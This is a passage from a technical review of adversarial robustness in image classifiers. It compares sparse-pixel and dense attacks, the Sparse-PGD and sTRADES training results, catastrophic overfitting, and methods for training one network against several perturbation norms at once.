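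Colour photographs are much harder to verify. The only CIFAR-10 network in the tests had 4,852 neurons, and Deng and colleagues tried to verify it on ten images with up to three pixels changed. Five images remained as candidates after known attacks, and FocusBranch proved four of them safe, in about five minutes each on average. A CIFAR-10 image has about 178 million possible sets of three pixels, but about 5 × 10^41 sets of twenty. No verifier in these tests comes close to handling twenty pixels on the large networks that researchers usually attack.

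Another approach is to classify many copies of an image, each with random pixels removed, and take a majority vote. This can guarantee robustness to sparse changes, but it requires many runs of the network for each image, and the guarantee applies to the vote rather than the original network.

The lack of a lower bound on robust accuracy matters little for L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks when attacks can change twenty pixels, because most of these networks' measured robust accuracies are already below 5%. It matters more for networks trained on sparse changes, some of which still classify more than half of all images correctly under every attack tried so far.

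## Training on sparse changes, or on both kinds

Training on L1 or sparse changes makes networks more robust to sparse attacks than L∞ training does, but less robust to dense ones. An L1-trained digit classifier has no robustness to dense changes of the usual size, while an L1-trained CIFAR-10 network has about three quarters of the dense robustness of an L∞-trained one. Training one CIFAR-10 network on both L1 and L∞ changes lowers robust accuracy by about five percentage points, far less than one might expect from the impossibility theorem.

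### Dense attacks on L1-trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh trained a digit network on L1 changes of up to 10. It had 78.5% accuracy under L1 attacks of that size but 0.0% under L∞ changes of 0.3. Robustness carried over much better on CIFAR-10, where their L1-trained network had 66.2% accuracy under L1 changes of 2000/255 and 53.4% under L∞ changes of 4/255. The L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had 71.0% accuracy under the same L∞ attack, but its robustness carried over much less well to L1 attacks.

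L1 training tends to spread sensitivity over many inputs, and a dense attacker can exploit all of them at once. This applies to both datasets, so it does not explain why one network failed completely and the other only partly. The budget sizes probably explain much of the difference.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 training budget | 10 | 7.8 |
| L1 size of the largest dense change | 235 | 48 |
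| Largest L2 size within the L1 budget | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| L2 size of the largest dense change | 8.4 | 0.87 |

On MNIST, the dense attacker can make a total change 23.5 times as large as any in training, and more than twice as large in L2. On CIFAR-10, the total change is only about six times as large as any in training, and the L2 size is less than a third of the training maximum. The L1-trained CIFAR-10 network therefore faced a much milder dense attack than the MNIST network did. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 would double both the total and L2 sizes of the dense attack and probably lower the network's 53.4% accuracy.

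The L1-trained digit network also seems to lack the threshold filters that protect L∞-trained digit networks. Tramèr and Boneh argue that such filters would have lowered its training loss by preventing the gradient-based attack used in training from finding L1 adversarial examples. Training happened to reach a solution with a higher loss but real L1 robustness. A network trained on L2 changes of up to 2 showed the same pattern, with only 0.4% accuracy under dense attacks.

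### Training against Sparse-PGD

Training on sparse changes requires an attack that works in few steps, because it must run on every batch. Croce and Hein used PGD₀ for this in 2019, but that training achieved little in later tests on CIFAR-10. In *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024) trained networks against PGD₀ and against their own attack, Sparse-PGD, and tested them with sAA. The 10-pixel and 20-pixel results below come from separately trained networks, and clean accuracy is for the 20-pixel networks.

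| Training attack | Training loss | Clean accuracy | 10 pixels | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | Standard | 77.5% | 15.1% | 2.4% |
| PGD₀ | TRADES | 90.0% | 13.9% | 4.5% |
| Sparse-PGD (sAT) | Standard | 84.5% | 57.4% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | TRADES | 89.8% | 71.6% | 61.7% |

Networks trained against PGD₀ were less robust to sparse attacks than L∞-trained networks, which kept at least 22.6% accuracy under 10-pixel attacks and 5.3% under 20-pixel attacks. The same type of network trained against Sparse-PGD reached 61.7% under 20-pixel attacks, and its clean accuracy was only about four points below that of an undefended ResNet-18.

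The standard loss uses only the attacked image and its label. TRADES uses both versions of the image:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(\tilde x)\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image x. The second measures how much the class probabilities for the attacked image x̃ differ from those for x, and β sets its weight. The network therefore learns the right answer from the clean image and to give a similar answer for the attacked one.

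Two details of the training attack greatly affected robust accuracy. To prepare sTRADES for attacks on 20 pixels, Zhong and colleagues let the training attack change 120 pixels. Robust accuracy was only 34.0% with a training limit of 20 pixels and 55.5% with a limit of 200. They also chose at random, for each batch, between the projected and unprojected versions of Sparse-PGD. Training with only one version gave 41.5% or 39.4%, depending on the version.

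Sparse training also raised measured robustness on other datasets. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, under attacks that could change 200 pixels, accuracy was 0.0% for an undefended network, 16.6% for an L1-trained network and 61.2% for a network trained with sAT. On German traffic signs, under attacks that could change 600 pixels, sAT raised accuracy from 0.3% to 85.4%.

The newer attack GRS lowers the CIFAR-10 figures somewhat. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that 31.9% of 2,000 images survived both sAA and GRS on the sAT network, and 56.3% did on the sTRADES network.

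### Patches within the pixel limit

Another experiment suggests that even these figures are too high. Zhong and Liu attacked an sTRADES network with the same 89.8% clean accuracy by changing up to two patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which reduced its accuracy to 46.7%. Two patches contain at most 18 pixels, so these attacks fit within a 20-pixel budget. If this is the same network, as the matching clean accuracy suggests, its true robust accuracy at 20 pixels is at most 46.7%, and sAA overestimated it by at least 15 points.

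The overestimate on the ImageNet subset is much larger. The sAT network's accuracy was 61.2% when sAA could choose any 200 pixels, but two patches of 10 by 10 pixels, which cover at most 200 pixels, reduced it to 10.0%. Both results come from 500 test images.

The training budgets, 120 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,200 on the ImageNet subset, allow the patches, so the networks are vulnerable to changes within their own training budget. The training attack evidently seldom found such changes. Zhong and Liu instead present the patch results as evidence that robustness does not carry over well to types of change unseen in training.

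Restricting the attacker to patches makes the search much easier. A 3-by-3 patch has 900 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 image, which gives about 400,000 pairs of positions, compared with about 5 × 10^41 sets of 20 pixels. Changing neighbouring pixels together may also do more damage than changing them separately, in which case a search that swaps scattered pixels could miss the best combinations.

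Sparse training still helps against patches. Under the two-patch attack, an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 1.7% accuracy, while a network trained on such patches kept 72.3%. These figures do not measure how well the patch-trained network would resist scattered pixels.

### Why sparse training is unstable

Sparse training can fail completely if the attack used in training takes too few steps. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, cut the training attack from 20 steps to one. Robust accuracy against 20-pixel attacks fell from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES.

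One of the failed sAT networks correctly classified 77.5% of clean images, 90.4% of images changed by the one-step attack, and none of those attacked with sAA. It had adapted to the particular changes used in training, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Since it was more accurate on the one-step attack's images than on clean ones, that attack's changes may have revealed the label.

In L∞ training, this failure typically comes from changes of the wrong size, and a weaker version of the same change can fool the network. Zhong and colleagues tested whether the same was true of sparse training by applying only part of each sparse change. At 20% of full strength, the failed network still classified 69.1% of images correctly, and at 60% it classified 88.0%. The one-step attack used in training also chose almost entirely different pixels from sAA. It was therefore changing the wrong pixels,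 and adjusting the size of its changes could not correct that. A larger pixel limit in training increased the overlap with sAA's pixels, which may be why training on 120 pixels worked better than training on 20.

Sparse training is also hard because a small update to the weights can move the worst attack to entirely different pixels. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst permitted changes to an image for two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. Zhong and colleagues show that the gradients used to update the weights satisfy

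$$\|\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta_2)\|\le a\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+b\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|+4c$$

Here L_S is the loss under the worst change in the budget, and a, b and c depend on the network. As the two sets of weights get closer, the first term shrinks to zero, but the distance between the attacks may not. Two changes of 120 pixels each can be up to 26.8 apart in L2 if they share no pixels, compared with at most 3.5 for two L∞ changes of 8/255.

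Zhong and colleagues also measured the gradients, because a large upper bound does not prove that they change so abruptly. The weight gradients produced by one-step and multi-step attacks differed on average by 15.8 for attacks on a single pixel and by less than 0.001 for L1, L2 and L∞ attacks. Only the sparse-trained network had suffered from catastrophic overfitting, so if catastrophic overfitting itself makes the loss rougher, this comparison overstates the effect of the budget's shape.

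A third experiment links rough gradients to failed training more directly. The 20-step version of sAT normally stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it. Without this early stopping, training with a 40-pixel limit led to catastrophic overfitting and much larger gradients, and training with a 120-pixel limit diverged.

Zhong and colleagues therefore smoothed the loss. They replaced each fixed label with a running average of the label and the network's predictions, so an image might count as 90% frog and 10% cat. They combined these soft labels with the TRADES loss and added random sparse noise to the training images. When they trained with a one-step attack, these changes raised robust accuracy under sAA to 63.0%, and training took 50 minutes instead of more than five hours. When they trained with a 20-step attack, soft labels and noise raised robust accuracy from 36.2%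 to 61.2% for sAT and from 61.7% to 65.5% for sTRADES, but clean accuracy for sTRADES fell from 89.8% to 82.2%.

Network design also mattered. ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network with about as many parameters as a ResNet-18, reached 78.6% with the one-step method. These gains come from tests with sAA, which missed many patch attacks on the original networks, so the new figures may also be too high.

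### Do sparse-robust classifiers resist dense attacks?

The tests of sAT, sTRADES and the smoothed versions described above all use sparse attacks, so they don't measure the L∞ robust accuracy of L0-trained networks. The convex-hull argument is also a poor basis for estimating these networks' dense robustness. It implies that a linear network robust to 20-pixel changes is also robust to dense changes of about 5/255, but these networks are far from linear when pixels change fully. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found a negative correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel, −0.29 for sAT and −0.13 for sTRADES.

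Results on handwritten digits are a better reason to think that one classifier could resist both kinds of attack. One version of Schott and colleagues' ABS ("analysis by synthesis") model rounds every pixel to black or white. It kept 82% accuracy when attacks could change 12 pixels. Rounding should also stop most dense attacks of size 0.3, because they can change the rounded colour of only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes.

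Rounding does weaken robustness in L1 and L2. The attacker no longer has to turn a black pixel fully white, since a value just above 0.5 has the same effect.

| Attack budget | Pixels the attacker can turn fully white | Pixels the attacker can push just past 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L0, 12 pixels | 12 | 12 |
| L1, 10 | 10 | almost 20 |
| L2, 2 | 4 | almost 16 |

This may explain why, as Tramèr and Boneh report, Schott and colleagues' models had either high L∞ robustness or high L2 robustness but not both. The rounding does not help a sparse attacker, because an L0 budget already lets the attacker change a pixel fully. So the difficulty of resisting L1, L2 and L∞ changes together on digits is not good evidence that L0 and L∞ robustness conflict.

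### Training on several budgets at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training one network against several attacks. Both run every attack on each training image. The "max" strategy then trains only on the changed image with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them and averages their losses. If the dense version of an image has a loss of 2.0 and the L1 version has a loss of 0.5, "max" trains only on the dense version, and "avg" trains on the average of the two losses, 1.25.

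The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results on 1,000 test images, with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2000/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, "avg" | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, "max" | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

A network that matched the L∞-trained one under dense attacks and the L1-trained one under L1 attacks could have a union robust accuracy as high as 66.2%, the lower of the two figures. The "max" strategy for combining the two kinds of training reached 61.1%, which is 5.1 points short of that limit, while the L∞-trained network fell almost 50 points short.

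The "max" network resisted the dense and L1 attacks on mostly the same images. It resisted only the dense attack on 4.6% of images and only the L1 attack on 1.4%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the type of change. The training strategy probably also contributes, because under "max" an image still has a high loss if either attack succeeds.

Tramèr and Boneh also ran their mixed attack, which uses part of each budget and updates the dense and L1 changes in turn. It lowered the "max" network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Since mixing gains nothing against a linear classifier, they take the small drop as a sign that the network is close to linear near the images. Combining dense changes with small rotations and shifts reduced accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on another CIFAR-10 network.

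On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained on L∞ changes of 0.3, L1 changes of 10 and L2 changes of 2. The loss of accuracy was much larger.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, "avg" | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
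| All three, "max" | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Without any conflict, accuracy against the union of attacks could have reached 71.8%. Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking, because joint training lowered the loss partly by making adversarial examples harder for the training attacks to find. The jointly trained networks learned threshold filters like those of the L∞-trained network, which made the L1 and L2 training attacks ineffective. The "max" network kept 75.7% accuracy under the gradient-based L2 PGD attack but only 56.0% under all L2 attacks, a much larger gap than for the network trained on L2 alone.

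### Later methods

Both strategies need more computation with every added attack, and both complete each attack separately before comparing the results. Multi steepest descent, the method from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), combines the attacks into one. At each step it computes an L∞, an L2 and an L1 update and continues from the one that gives the highest loss. This method was used to train the first CIFAR-10 network intended to resist attacks in all three norms.

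Croce and Hein later proposed an approach that takes less compute, in which a network already robust to one norm is briefly fine-tuned on L1 and L∞ changes. They leave out L2 because a linear classifier that resists L1 and L∞ changes also has some guaranteed L2 robustness, but whether that guarantee is large enough depends on the radii. *S2O* (2026), which adds a term to the training loss for multi-norm training, reports the best union robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii. Both use an L1 radius of 12, one with 2/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2, and the other with 8/255 and 1.5. The linear guarantee covers L2 changes of only about 0.31 and 0.61 respectively, which is less than the L2 radius in each set.

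L∞ training can also make a classifier more robust to attacks in other norms without using those attacks in training. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) added random noise to the network's input and adjusted the noise's distribution during training. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under the union of L∞, L2 and L1 attacks by 14% to 20% for four L∞ training methods. The method avoids most of the extra computation of multi-attack training, which could take up to ten times as long as L∞ training alone.

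Recent results on harder datasets are still low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several networks taken from a curve connecting trained networks and chooses among them for each image.

| Dataset | Union, multi steepest descent | Union, *Robust CurveMoE* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.21% | 18.23% |
| ImageNet-100 | 35.84% | 39.65% |

On CIFAR-100, the new method kept 28.40% accuracy under L1 attacks alone. About ten percent of images were classified correctly under the L1 attacks but misclassified under an L2 or L∞ attack, so sparse attacks were not the only obstacle. On ImageNet-100, clean accuracy was 73.58%, almost twice the union accuracy.

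All these methods use L1 as the sparse norm, and their results do not show robustness to a twenty-pixel attack. Networks trained only on L1 changes had about 17% accuracy under that attack.

### What causes the remaining cost

The CIFAR-10 budgets are not mutually exclusive in the sense of Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, since even the L∞-trained network does better on average than a trivial classifier. The "max" network averaged 64.1% across the two attacks, and would have averaged 68.6% if there were no conflict. A milder conflict in the data could explain the 4.5-point gap, but so could too little network capacity or training attacks that were too weak.

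Limited capacity is the least likely of these explanations. Both jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% training accuracy, and Tramèr and Boneh conclude that joint training widened the gap between training and test robustness. If the 100% refers to attacked images, as this conclusion implies, the networks were large enough to fit both kinds of change but were less robust on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised the training images because they could not find features that resist both attacks.

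Perfect training accuracy does not rule out a conflict in the data, because a classifier could reach it even in the theorem's artificial model. With 10,000 weak features, two random examples are typically about 141 apart in L2, while the dense attack moves an example by only 4 and the L1 attack by 2. A classifier could therefore memorise the training examples and classify all of them correctly under both attacks, but its average accuracy under those attacks on new examples could not exceed 50%. Poor generalisation could come from a real conflict or from too few training images.

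Weak training attacks clearly matter on MNIST, where they led the network to mask its gradients. The CIFAR-10 results show no such masking, since the "max" network's accuracy was 63.1% under SLIDE, the gradient-based L1 attack used in training, and nearly the same, 62.5%, under all L1 attacks combined. A better training attack might still have produced a more robust network. In sparse training, for example, replacing PGD₀ with Sparse-PGD raised accuracy under sAA from 4.5% to 61.7% with the TRADES loss. The PGD₀ results alone could easily have suggested that robustness to twenty changed pixels is impossible on photographs.

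More training data would help show whether the five-point drop comes from a conflict in the images or from poor generalisation. Researchers could train networks on L∞ changes, on L1 changes and on both, using equally strong attacks and increasing numbers of images. If the drop shrank towards zero, the original network probably lacked data. If it remained after every network had stopped improving, a conflict would become more likely.

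For sparse attacks proper, the comparison would need one network trained on 20-pixel changes, one on L∞ changes and one on both. The tests would also have to include patches, because without them the sparse-trained network might appear to keep 61.7% accuracy when its true accuracy is at most 46.7%. If sAA found the jointly trained network's weaknesses more easily, that network could really keep 46% and still seem to have lost about 15 points to a conflict between the two kinds of training.
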